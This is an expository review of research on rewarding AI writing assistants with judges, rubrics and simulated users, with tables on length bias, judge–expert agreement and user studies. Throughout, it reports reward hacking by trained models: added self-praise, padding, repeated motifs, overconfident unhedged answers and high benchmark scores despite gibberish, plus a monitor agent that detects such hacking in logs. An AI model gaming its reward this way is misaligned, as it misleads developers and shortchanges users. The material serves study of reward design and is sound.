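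The rewritten guidance rewards omission. Its most heavily weighted criterion is whether a section sticks to its purpose, and one stray detail caps that score at 5. Under this guidance, an abstract should report only broad gains, not exact results, and a related-work section should never mention the paper's own method. This corrects the checklist's main fault but introduces house rules that many good papers break. The abstract of *WebVR*, for example, reports a precise agreement figure.

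### Scores before and after training

Li, Jin and colleagues then used the rubrics as a reward for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on 2,244 sections, with 16 attempts per group and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. Next, they searched for a new rubric that exposed the trained model's remaining faults, and trained again with both rubrics. A third search produced a rubric that they used only for testing.

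GPT-5.6 judged the tests. The table scales the scores so that the expert text always gets 10.

| Writer | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the model scored higher than the experts on the rubric it had trained on, and a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen a large improvement. But its score on rubric 2 fell from 10.4 to 7.0, so training had introduced faults that the untrained model didn't have. Its score on rubric 3 didn't change.

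The second round repaired the damage and raised the score on rubric 3 from 8.4 to 9.6. This is the best evidence of a real gain, because rubric 3 was never used as a reward. The paper ranks each writer by its lowest score on the three rubrics, which puts the trained model first with 9.6 and Claude 5.5 Opus second with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score is on rubric 1, which the trained model had trained on. The two are tied on rubric 3, though that comparison is harder on the trained model because the search designed the rubric to expose that model's particular faults.

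The method gave mixed results on other kinds of writing, each tested after one round of training. For continuations of novels, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than any other model's. For sections of Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without special training. Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that the trained model or its judge was too weak for that task.

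People graded only a few texts. In a blind comparison, the researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. On stories, the trained model won by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be chance, but the readers had devised the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a model trained on an ordinary rubric, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the rubric from experts.

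### Does the rubric detect quality or human origin?

The search keeps any criterion that separates expert text from model text, even if it has little to do with good writing. The optimised meta-prompt explicitly requires the rubric to separate excellent human writing from model completions. A rubric that only detected human authorship would pass the researchers' main test perfectly.

They therefore checked whether the rubric also distinguished good human writing from bad. Well-written human papers led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. The scores therefore depend on something besides authorship, since a rubric that only detected human origin should give all three groups about the same lead.

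It is less certain what that something is. Muse Spark 1.1 appears to have sorted the papers by writing quality, and it had also picked the 13 "expert" papers from 400 candidates, so the gradient may show only that the rubric's scores match another model's judgments of academic prose. Even the poorly written papers scored above GPT-5.6's sections. The rubric may give some credit for human origin, or GPT-5.6's sections may have been worse.

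Rubric 2 is further evidence against a general detector of human writing, since it scored eight of the ten models in the paper's comparison above the experts. The search had targeted one trained model, and the rubric seems to capture that model's bad habits rather than the qualities that distinguish human writing.

In the story experiment, at least one obvious sign of authorship, sentence length, evidently made little difference to the rubric score. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human originals, 13 in the untrained model's continuations and 27 after training. When Li, Jin and colleagues added a separate reward for matching the human authors' sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric therefore couldn't stop the model from drifting away from human style.

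The rubric search on novels also avoided circular selection of experts, because its human authors were Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, not writers chosen by a language model. The starting rubrics already favoured the human text by 0.16 points on average, and the optimised rubrics favoured it by 2.77. The complete reversal on academic papers is therefore probably due more to the checklist rubrics than to a general inability to recognise good human prose.

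The biggest gap is that no independent readers compared the experts' and models' sections blind. The published section may usually be better, but the repair counts it as better every time. If readers preferred the model's version in some cases, the search would train the rubric to rank the worse section higher.

### Experts rank the human reviews first

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers. Each compared two anonymous literature reviews on a topic they knew, judging coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness. Excluding ties, human reviews beat AI systems' reviews on overall usefulness 77% of the time.

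Zhao and colleagues summarise the results as *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which only differences between ratings matter. On the usual scale, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The next table compares the experts' ratings for overall usefulness with those from Qwen3-235B, an open model acting as the judge on 500 of the comparisons.

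| Writer of the review | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts' ratings imply that a human review would beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time, while the judge's ratings imply it would win about once in 280,000 attempts. A sample of 500 is too small to support odds that extreme, but the judge must have chosen GPT-5.2 almost every time.

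The judge agreed with the experts much more closely on the AI systems than on human writing. It ranked people eighth out of ten, but it put the other nine in nearly the same order as the experts did. With the human reviews left out, the correlation between the two orders is about 0.97, based on the published ratings.

This also changes how to interpret the judge's best result. Zhao and colleagues report that its correlation with the experts was 0.55 on literature coverage, compared with 0.47 on overall usefulness, and conclude that it agrees moderately well with experts when the task is close to checking a list of papers. But on coverage, too, the judge rated the human reviews at 378 and GPT-5.2 at 2,439. The moderate correlation comes from agreement on the order of the AI systems, since the judge missed the better coverage that experts saw in the human reviews.

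A developer could therefore use this judge to find out which of two AI systems writes better reviews, and still be misled about how to improve the best one. Experts thought GPT-5.2's reviews were worse than human ones on every quality, but a developer who followed the judge's ratings would treat GPT-5.2's reviews as the ones to imitate.

Stronger judges agreed more closely with the experts without any repair. The correlation on overall usefulness was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, these correlations don't rule out the same mistake, because a judge that placed the human reviews sixth and ordered everything else perfectly would still score 0.82.

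Zhao and colleagues also propose a fix, LitJudge, which learns from experts' verdicts rather than relying on an assumption that people write better. Before each decision, the judge receives earlier comparisons with a similar structure or topic, along with the experts' choices. It also receives research suggestions taken from human reviews, which could bias it towards human writing. The correlation rose to 0.79 for Qwen3-235B and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it covers the same ten entrants, 0.98 is possible only if the human reviews rank first or second. The main test used the same 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation, which may inflate these results, but the judge also improved on held-out subfields.

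### Documents from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, is a broader test built from real tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks, such as preparing legal memos, slide decks and spreadsheets, take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in each field compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

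The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. In the 2026 conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues round these figures to 66% and 71% and explain that the grader also receives a rubric.

These rates give partial credit. If $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ is the grader's, each coded as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, agreement is the average of

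$$1 - |H - A|$$

A grader that called every comparison a tie, without reading anything, would score at least 50%. The automated grader's lead over that baseline is at most three-quarters of the experts' lead, so the five-point gap in the headline figures makes it look closer to the experts than it is.

Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. It was lower for capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own responses. A developer who trained an OpenAI assistant on this grader would be using it where it is least reliable. OpenAI still recommends comparison by human experts.

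The experts who graded the work in this study may also have been biased. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that stylistic habits could have revealed the identity of some models, including em dashes in OpenAI's work and occasional references by Grok, xAI's model, to itself. An expert who distrusts AI could have marked such work down because a model produced it, which is the opposite of the judges' error.

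Agreement can be far higher when graders answer narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), an automated grader and human experts agreed 96.2% of the time on whether professional work met individual criteria, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Criteria that people almost never dispute are useful for catching missing pieces, but they can't settle which of two complete documents is better. Graders disagree more on overall scores. On business case studies, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between human and automated scores, and the automated judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient. The two scores fell within ten points 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two human graders.

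### Experts who disagree

Aligning a judge with experts is simpler if the experts share a standard. On literature reviews, that depended heavily on the question.

| Quality | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Claim support | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

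Experts mostly agreed on which review was more useful, so the judge's low score there is a real failure. They agreed much less on which review supported its claims better or suggested better research. The judge agreed with an expert on research suggestions slightly more often than another expert did. The rates of agreement between experts are all consistent with a sample of only 36 pairs of verdicts, which would make each rate uncertain by six to eight points, but the gap between 86% and 56% is too large to dismiss.

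In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical soundness, novelty and market size. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved up or down by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. In GRPO, even a one-point difference can change which attempt the assistant learns from.

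Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, score proposals as each expert would. They adjusted the model using the expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to apply. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so some may have described a standard they hadn't used.

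An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at applying written criteria, and a stronger one might have benefited from them. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about rubrics that developers build by asking experts what they value. A grader can instead learn from experts' writing or verdicts, but the developer must then choose which experts it learns from. Lin and colleagues argue that a grader should represent several expert views instead of imitating one. But a terminal reward has to reduce those views to a single number, so an assistant trained on it would still learn one compromise between them.

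## How training against a judge changes length and polish

A judge can misjudge many drafts without doing much harm if its errors are random, because training repeats the comparison over thousands of groups and random errors push the assistant in different directions. But errors that always favour the same quality add up. Wang, Hao and colleagues split a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and define *reward hacking* as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

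### Four drafts and a bonus for length

Suppose the assistant writes four drafts of the optimism post, and the judge adds half a point for every 300 words above 600. The last two columns show the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the true quality and from the judge's scores.

| Draft | Words | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
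| A | 600 | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.17 | −1.26 |
| B | 600 | 7.2 | 7.2 | +1.18 | −0.63 |
| C | 1,200 | 6.8 | 7.8 | −1.52 | +1.26 |
| D | 900 | 7.1 | 7.6 | +0.51 | +0.63 |

The average score is 7.4. B is the best draft, but its score is below average, so training makes it less likely. Training reinforces C the most, even though it is the worst draft. The newsletter writer, who wanted about 400 words, will get longer posts.

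A much smaller bonus would also produce a wrong ranking. True quality varies by only 0.4 points in this group, so any bonus above 0.2 points per 300 words puts C ahead of B. The same judge could do well in a test where one text is two or three points better than the other.

If all four drafts were equally long, subtracting the average score would remove the bonus. But drafts in a group usually vary in length, and training on them will tend to make the assistant write longer ones. The next group then varies around a higher average length, and its longest draft has the advantage again. Length stops growing only when the extra words lower a draft's score by more than the bonus raises it, or when the assistant reaches a word limit.

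GRPO can contribute to longer drafts even with an unbiased judge. The original formula divides each attempt's effect by its length, so training discourages each word of a bad 1,200-word draft half as strongly as each word of an equally bad 600-word one. Some later variants give every word in a group the same weight.

### An assistant that explains its own work

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of growth at Alibaba. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base for creative writing twice, with a different reward each time. One reward, used with GRPO, came from a *scalar reward model*, which was trained on about 200,000 pairs of responses to give each response a single number.

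The other reward came from comparisons. A judge model reads two drafts, writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both drafts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues had trained this judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts, rewarding it for scoring the preferred text higher. When the assistant produces a group of drafts, the program picks one of them at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it:

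$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the judge's scores for draft $i$ and for the reference, and $A_i$ is the advantage used in training. Training skips a group of 16 drafts if 13 or more of the verdicts are the same, because the reference was probably unusually strong or weak.

This method limits how much a draft can gain from one exaggerated feature, since a narrow win and a huge one both count as +1, but it doesn't remove bias in the judge. If the comparing judge also gave half a point per 300 words and D were the reference, C would get +1 and B would get −1.

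The measured difference was still large:

| Assistant | Average length | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero, trained with comparisons | 1,292 | 58 |
| In-house model trained on example texts | 1,251 | 125 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for length, but the data are mostly Chinese, so the figures probably count characters or tokens. Self-explanation, text that tells the user how well the response meets the request, made up 22% of the output with the scalar reward and 4% with comparisons. If the totals include it, it accounts for about 360 of the 580-unit difference between the two assistants. The writing itself was also 18% longer with the scalar reward.

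The paper's examples come from two assistants that started from the in-house model instead of the base model. In one example, a user asked for a message to a friend who had just been through a breakup, using food as a metaphor. The assistant trained with the scalar reward wrote the message, then added an analysis of its own metaphors that praised the message for balancing empathy with respect for boundaries. The user would have to delete this analysis before sending the message. The assistant trained with comparisons stopped at the end of the message.

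Training with comparisons didn't always prevent the habit. Another user wanted the text of a farewell card for a cat they had lived with for 15 years. The assistant trained with the scalar reward offered four versions and a list of design notes. The assistant trained with comparisons wrote a single poem but added five notes on its design.

### A more accurate grader that trained a worse writer

The scalar reward model had agreed with the recorded preferences more often than the comparing judge, picking the preferred text 64.7% and 62.8% of the time on two in-house sets of writing pairs, compared with 57.5% and 54.8%. A developer choosing between them by agreement rate would have picked the reward model, which led to longer, more self-congratulatory text. Agreement rate is measured on existing texts, but training produces new texts that are optimized for a higher score.

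Jia and colleagues found that the scalar-trained assistant's responses turned into largely unreadable gibberish. The assistant still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic grading. This was the highest score of any model they tested, ahead of Writing-Zero's 8.29. Their own grader, a reward model trained on annotated responses to their test requests, gave the scalar-trained assistant 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84.

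The collapse also makes the length comparison less impressive, because an assistant that has begun to write gibberish is easy to beat. The experiment changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from comparing drafts, writing criticism first, or ignoring the size of a win.

Jia and colleagues trained a different model, Writing-R1, with comparisons from the in-house model. On 166 requests, human judges preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the model it started from 13 times, with 106 ties. This is good evidence that a learned grader can improve creative writing, because the result is too lopsided to be chance and doesn't depend on another automatic grader.

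The case for comparisons over the scalar reward is weaker. When the scalar-trained model started from the same in-house model as Writing-R1, people preferred Writing-R1 by 28 to 18, with 120 ties, and chance could easily produce that lead. The company's automatic grader gave the starting model 3.31, the scalar-trained model 3.69 and Writing-R1 3.93, so the scalar reward achieved about three-fifths of Writing-R1's gain. Starting from a model that could already write well may have protected the scalar-trained model from the collapse.

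### Planting a bias in the judge

Nobody can observe true quality during ordinary training, so a rising score may reflect better writing or a better imitation of what the judge rewards. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by deliberately adding a bias. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge checked only whether the response had a particular feature and added 0.5 to the score if it did. The researchers trained the assistant, a small model called Qwen3-4B, on the total score and tracked the two parts separately.

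The experiments covered four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format, and praise of the response itself. Each feature was the planted bias in two training runs, one on general instructions and one on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the assistant learned to produce the feature, and the total score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

The start of the hacking varied from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues relate the timing to how often the feature accompanied good responses during the first 60 steps, which they measure with an odds ratio:

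$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{g/(1-g)}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the shares of good and bad responses that have the feature, so a ratio of 1 means that it is equally common in both. Blessings in health answers had a ratio of 1.02, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise had ratios of 0.57 and 0.53 in the two tasks, and hacking began at steps 460 and 478. When a feature is common in good responses, training reinforces it from the start along with them.

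The researchers didn't plant a length bias. But long answers are often more complete, so length probably has a high ratio in many tasks. If the pattern from these six runs holds, an assistant would pick up a judge's length bias early in training.

Rewarding self-praise did the most harm. On a health benchmark, training with only the rubric judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The health assistant trained with the bonus also fell from 4.5 to 3.3 on WritingBench, although its training had nothing to do with creative writing. The version trained without the bonus scored 4.1.

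Another judge might have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares chat answers, the self-praising assistant trained on general instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same qualities that the assistant had learned to produce.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It receives the requests, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the assistant is exploiting, and narrows down when the change began. The best version detected all six cases. Its estimate of the starting point was within 16 steps of the researchers' reference in five cases and 82 steps too late in the sixth, a format bias. Simpler monitors that inspected one step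 at a time missed three of the six.

Looking for change over time suits this problem, because a single self-congratulatory closing paragraph may look harmless. However, each of these six runs contained hacking and had only one planted bias, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would tell several biases apart.

### The word "galactic" in nearly every story

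Real graders have biases that nobody planted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model against a reward model that had learned from people's choices between stories. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

The stories had other faults that look like ambition or polish at first glance. Baldo and colleagues had a language model catalogue these faults during training. It described 15 kinds, including:

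- Dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles. In one example, a character wants to die and another replies that he is already dead.
- Epilogues that continue after the story has ended, restate its theme and close on a poetic line.
- Stakes that grow out of all proportion, such as a sheep whose existence keeps a continent from destruction.
- Opponents who give up their beliefs after one short speech, often in tears.
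- Invented system logs and official documents that interrupt the story without advancing it.

Training can make the same device, such as an epilogue or a grand theme, appear in every story. This repetition is a problem even though the device can suit an individual story, and a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect it.

The catalogue first listed excessive length at step 25, then listed it again at steps 30 and 45 with slightly different descriptions. The assistant evidently kept writing too much after the first description was added.

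### Penalties that change during training

The catalogue also served as a repair. Baldo and colleagues subtract a penalty for each fault that a judge finds in a response:

$$r = s - 0.5\,n$$

Here $r$ is the reward used in training, $s$ is the reward model's score, and $n$ is the number of faults on the current list that the judge finds in the response.

Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large open model, is shown 32 recent responses and which of them scored above their group's average. It looks for a fault that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed faults. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses triggers it. This method responds to new faults sooner than the rubric search by Li, Jin and colleagues, which looked for them only between rounds of training.

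Two penalties, for excessive length and a needless epilogue, would reduce the score of draft C of the optimism post from 7.8 to 6.8. The average for the four drafts would fall to 7.15, so training would discourage C and slightly favour B. But D would clearly have the highest score, 7.6, at 900 words, so training with a penalty for obviously excessive length would still reward moderate padding.

The measured effect on stories was:

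| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, rates 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. Training without penalties ended with a higher reward-model score but worse stories. A developer could have avoided most of the decline by stopping at the best checkpoint, so the 3.2-point difference between the two best scores is perhaps the fairest estimate of what the penalties add.

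GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so the assistant may have learned to avoid what this particular model marks down. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other judges confirmed the improvement, but the paper reports no such check for stories. It gives no human ratings of either the stories or the counselling replies.

The counselling experiment included training on conversations, which is closer to collaborative writing. A simulated patient answered the assistant, and the reward was the average of the reward model's scores for up to four of the assistant's replies. The assistant still learned to hack the reward, and its scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues had thought that training on conversations might prevent this because the reward model could detect when the assistant repeated itself. One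 recurrent fault was asking several questions at once, which the interactivity rubric in *COLLABLLM* would do little to discourage.

### Shorter answers with more confidence

Length seems the easiest bias to correct, because a program can count words. Researchers first corrected for it in evaluation. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark from 2024, adjusts win rates for answer length. This makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by writing longer answers, but it doesn't change a reward used in training.

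A developer can also subtract a length penalty from the reward. In the four-draft example, subtracting 0.5 points per 300 words above 600 would make each draft's reward match its true quality exactly. But the developer wouldn't know the right amount. A penalty of 1 point per 300 words would give C 5.8 and D 6.6, putting D below A even though D is slightly better. Real drafts may also be longer for a good reason, such as including the writer's own story, and the penalty would lower their scores too.

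In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when training penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a reward model's score minus a penalty for every token, and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the highest penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
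|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses by about 17%, as intended. But the model also became more confident while giving far fewer correct answers to open questions, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

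Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, because correcting one bias moves the pressure of training onto another. Reward models tend to give hedged text lower scores. Under a length penalty, dropping a qualification reduces the penalty and may also raise the reward model's score. In the optimism post, "some people find that writing a diary helps" could become "writing a diary helps". The experiment used factual questions, however, and a length penalty might have a different side effect on personal writing.

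In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reward models penalize hedging. They tested five models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

The same tests showed that efforts to remove length bias can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce the preference for verbosity, scored them lower and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution.

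Their own repair changes the reward model's internal calculations. They average the model's internal representations of long answers and of short ones, and take the difference as a direction that stands for length. They then remove that direction from the representation of each new answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In this formula, $h$ is the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the model, and $p$ is the unit vector in the length direction. The repair narrowed the gap between concise and expanded solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. It also reduced the penalty on uncertainty.

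It worked poorly on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, and on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Polish is probably more like these biases than like length. It includes self-praise, neat formatting and profound-sounding dialogue, which look so different on the page that a single direction may not capture them all. Zhou and colleagues blamed both length and format for distracting their small judge of code, so correcting for length alone would not have been enough.

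### Why a repaired judge can pass its test

Developers usually check a repair on a fixed collection of texts. Lamparth and colleagues show that this check can be misleading, using a published method that fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and then subtracts it from the reward. On one benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the method appeared to work almost completely.

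That figure pools answers to different requests. When the researchers compared answers to the same request, the four stronger reward models all favoured shorter answers after the repair, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer ones. GRPO only compares answers to the same request, so this second measurement is the one that matters for training.

They also prove, more generally, that no score calculated on a fixed collection of texts can reliably separate a successful repair from one that substitutes another bias or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every text. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward, repair and test texts but different starting models. The test results are identical, but training leads to a different outcome in each case. This is possible because training can produce texts that are not in the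 collection, and its outcome depends partly on the starting model.

In their counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues used their catalogue of faults to build about 15,000 new preference pairs and retrained the reward model on them. Its accuracy on test pairs was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. The assistant trained on the new reward model again got worse on the outside benchmark, and most of its faults were new.

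Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair to a biased reward by optimising against it. A developer can train an assistant briefly with the corrected reward, or have it write many answers and select the one with the highest reward. The developer then measures correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, using at least two starting models. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem. Researchers reported better results from the trained models for twelve of the repairs, so those repairs may well have helped, but the researchers didn't track what else had changed.

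Such a test can find only side effects someone thinks to measure. For the optimism post, a developer could count words and look for overconfident claims but miss that the shorter drafts had dropped the newsletter writer's own story.

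## Do higher judge scores mean better help for real users?

The most direct way to check a reward is to train an assistant on it and have people use that assistant. Suh and colleagues did this with a judge's score and found that whether people noticed an improvement depended on which simulated user the assistant was trained with.

### The same judges with two kinds of simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They used the same two judges and rubric for every copy and changed only the user simulator. The judges received the user's goal and scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, not just its final artifact. Many of the training conversations probably had no artifact, because the requests covered all sorts of things people ask chatbots.

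The *role-playing* simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model with nearly the same instructions that Wu and colleagues gave theirs. For the *fitted* simulator, the researchers trained the same model to predict what real people had typed to ChatGPT, using messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The method follows *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which reports that simulators trained this way behave more like people than prompted ones do.

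Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with two of three assistants at once for at least five rounds. After every message, the participant saw the two replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The table shows the judges' scores, rescaled to 100, next to the participants' choices.

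| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with fitted user | Win rate with people against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, roughly from "moderately helpful" to "quite helpful" on the judges' rubric. People chose that assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), which is consistent with no improvement, though the study could have missed a small one. People chose the assistant trained with the fitted user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points), and over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

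A developer who tested both trained assistants with the role-playing user would have seen scores of 88.5 and 88.7 and concluded that they were equally good. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier studies usually tested assistants this way, with the same kind of simulated user as in training.

### A checklist and three other judges

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations from WildChat, provided a second measure. The assistant receives a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own checklist of about 11 items, and three judge models not used in training voted on whether the reply met each item. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more items, and ties count as half a win.

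The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 55.4% of the time against the untrained assistant, and the one trained with the fitted user won 68.4% of the time. The improvement is smaller than these win rates suggest. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of all checklist items, while the trained ones met 53.6% and 61.5%, or about 0.3 and 1.2 more items per reply.

The gap in items met between the two trained assistants was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. It was 11.8 points in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding depend mostly on problem-solving ability, whereas open-ended tasks depend on adapting to the user over a conversation. But WildBench tests only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so writing better replies there doesn't show that the assistant leads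 a conversation better.

People's preference was also weaker than the checklist result, even though they tested the assistants only on writing, where the checklists showed some of the largest gaps. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different requests and different rules for winning. Still, the 68.4% figure doesn't measure the share of users who would be better served.

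### How an easy user inflates the score

Suh and colleagues blame the poor result of role-playing on *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the conditions in training and those in use. Models prompted to play users write clear, cooperative messages, while real users leave things out, rephrase their requests confusingly and get frustrated.

Suppose the newsletter writer's assistant has just written a generic essay on optimism. A role-playing user might reply, "Please make it warmer, cut it to 400 words and add a personal story in the middle." Almost any assistant could follow these instructions and earn a high score. The real writer might just type "no, too cheerful", and the assistant would have had little practice in working out what to change.

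The table supports this explanation. The untrained assistant scored 68.5 with the role-playing user and 60.9 with the fitted one, so a conversation's score depends partly on how well the user explains things. Scores also fell as conversations with the fitted user got longer, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-playing user. Scores hardly changed with length in conversations with the role-playing user.

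A larger model didn't make role-playing clearly more useful. Suh and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more fluently without becoming more like real users. Assistants trained with fitted simulators did improve as the simulators grew, meeting 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the checklist items with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Some of the benefit did not require fitting a simulator. When the role-playing conversations opened with a real person's first message, the trained assistant met 56.6% of the items instead of 53.6%. Giving the simulated users different temperaments as well raised this to 57.7%. Together, these changes closed about half of the gap to the assistant trained with the fitted user.

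In the study with people, the fitted simulator's conversations began with real messages, while the role-playing simulator invented its own. The participants' preference may therefore come partly from more realistic opening requests.

### What the experiment can't say about the judges

The judges and rubric stayed the same, so they can't explain why one trained assistant did better than the other. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, but the checklist results came out in the same order when they repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant.

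However, the experiment doesn't show that the judges' scores are sound. Even with the fitted user, the assistant trained on role-playing scored 12 points above the untrained one, yet people had no clear preference between them. If unrealistic users were the only problem, participants should have noticed some of that difference. Perhaps the fitted user is still too easy, or the gains were in requests other than writing. The judges may also reward things people don't value.

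The participants' comments give some support to this last possibility. People who preferred the assistant trained on role-playing mentioned its thoroughness and clean structure, but others found it stiff and full of bullet points, which looks like polish bias. A better judge might have produced a useful assistant even with the role-playing user, but the experiment didn't vary the judges.

Another experiment in the same paper raises doubts about whether simulated conversations were needed. During training, the assistant wrote the next reply in logged conversations between people and chatbots, and the same judges scored each reply separately. On WildBench, this assistant effectively tied with the one trained with the fitted user, winning 49.3% of their comparisons, and it beat all the assistants trained with role-playing users.

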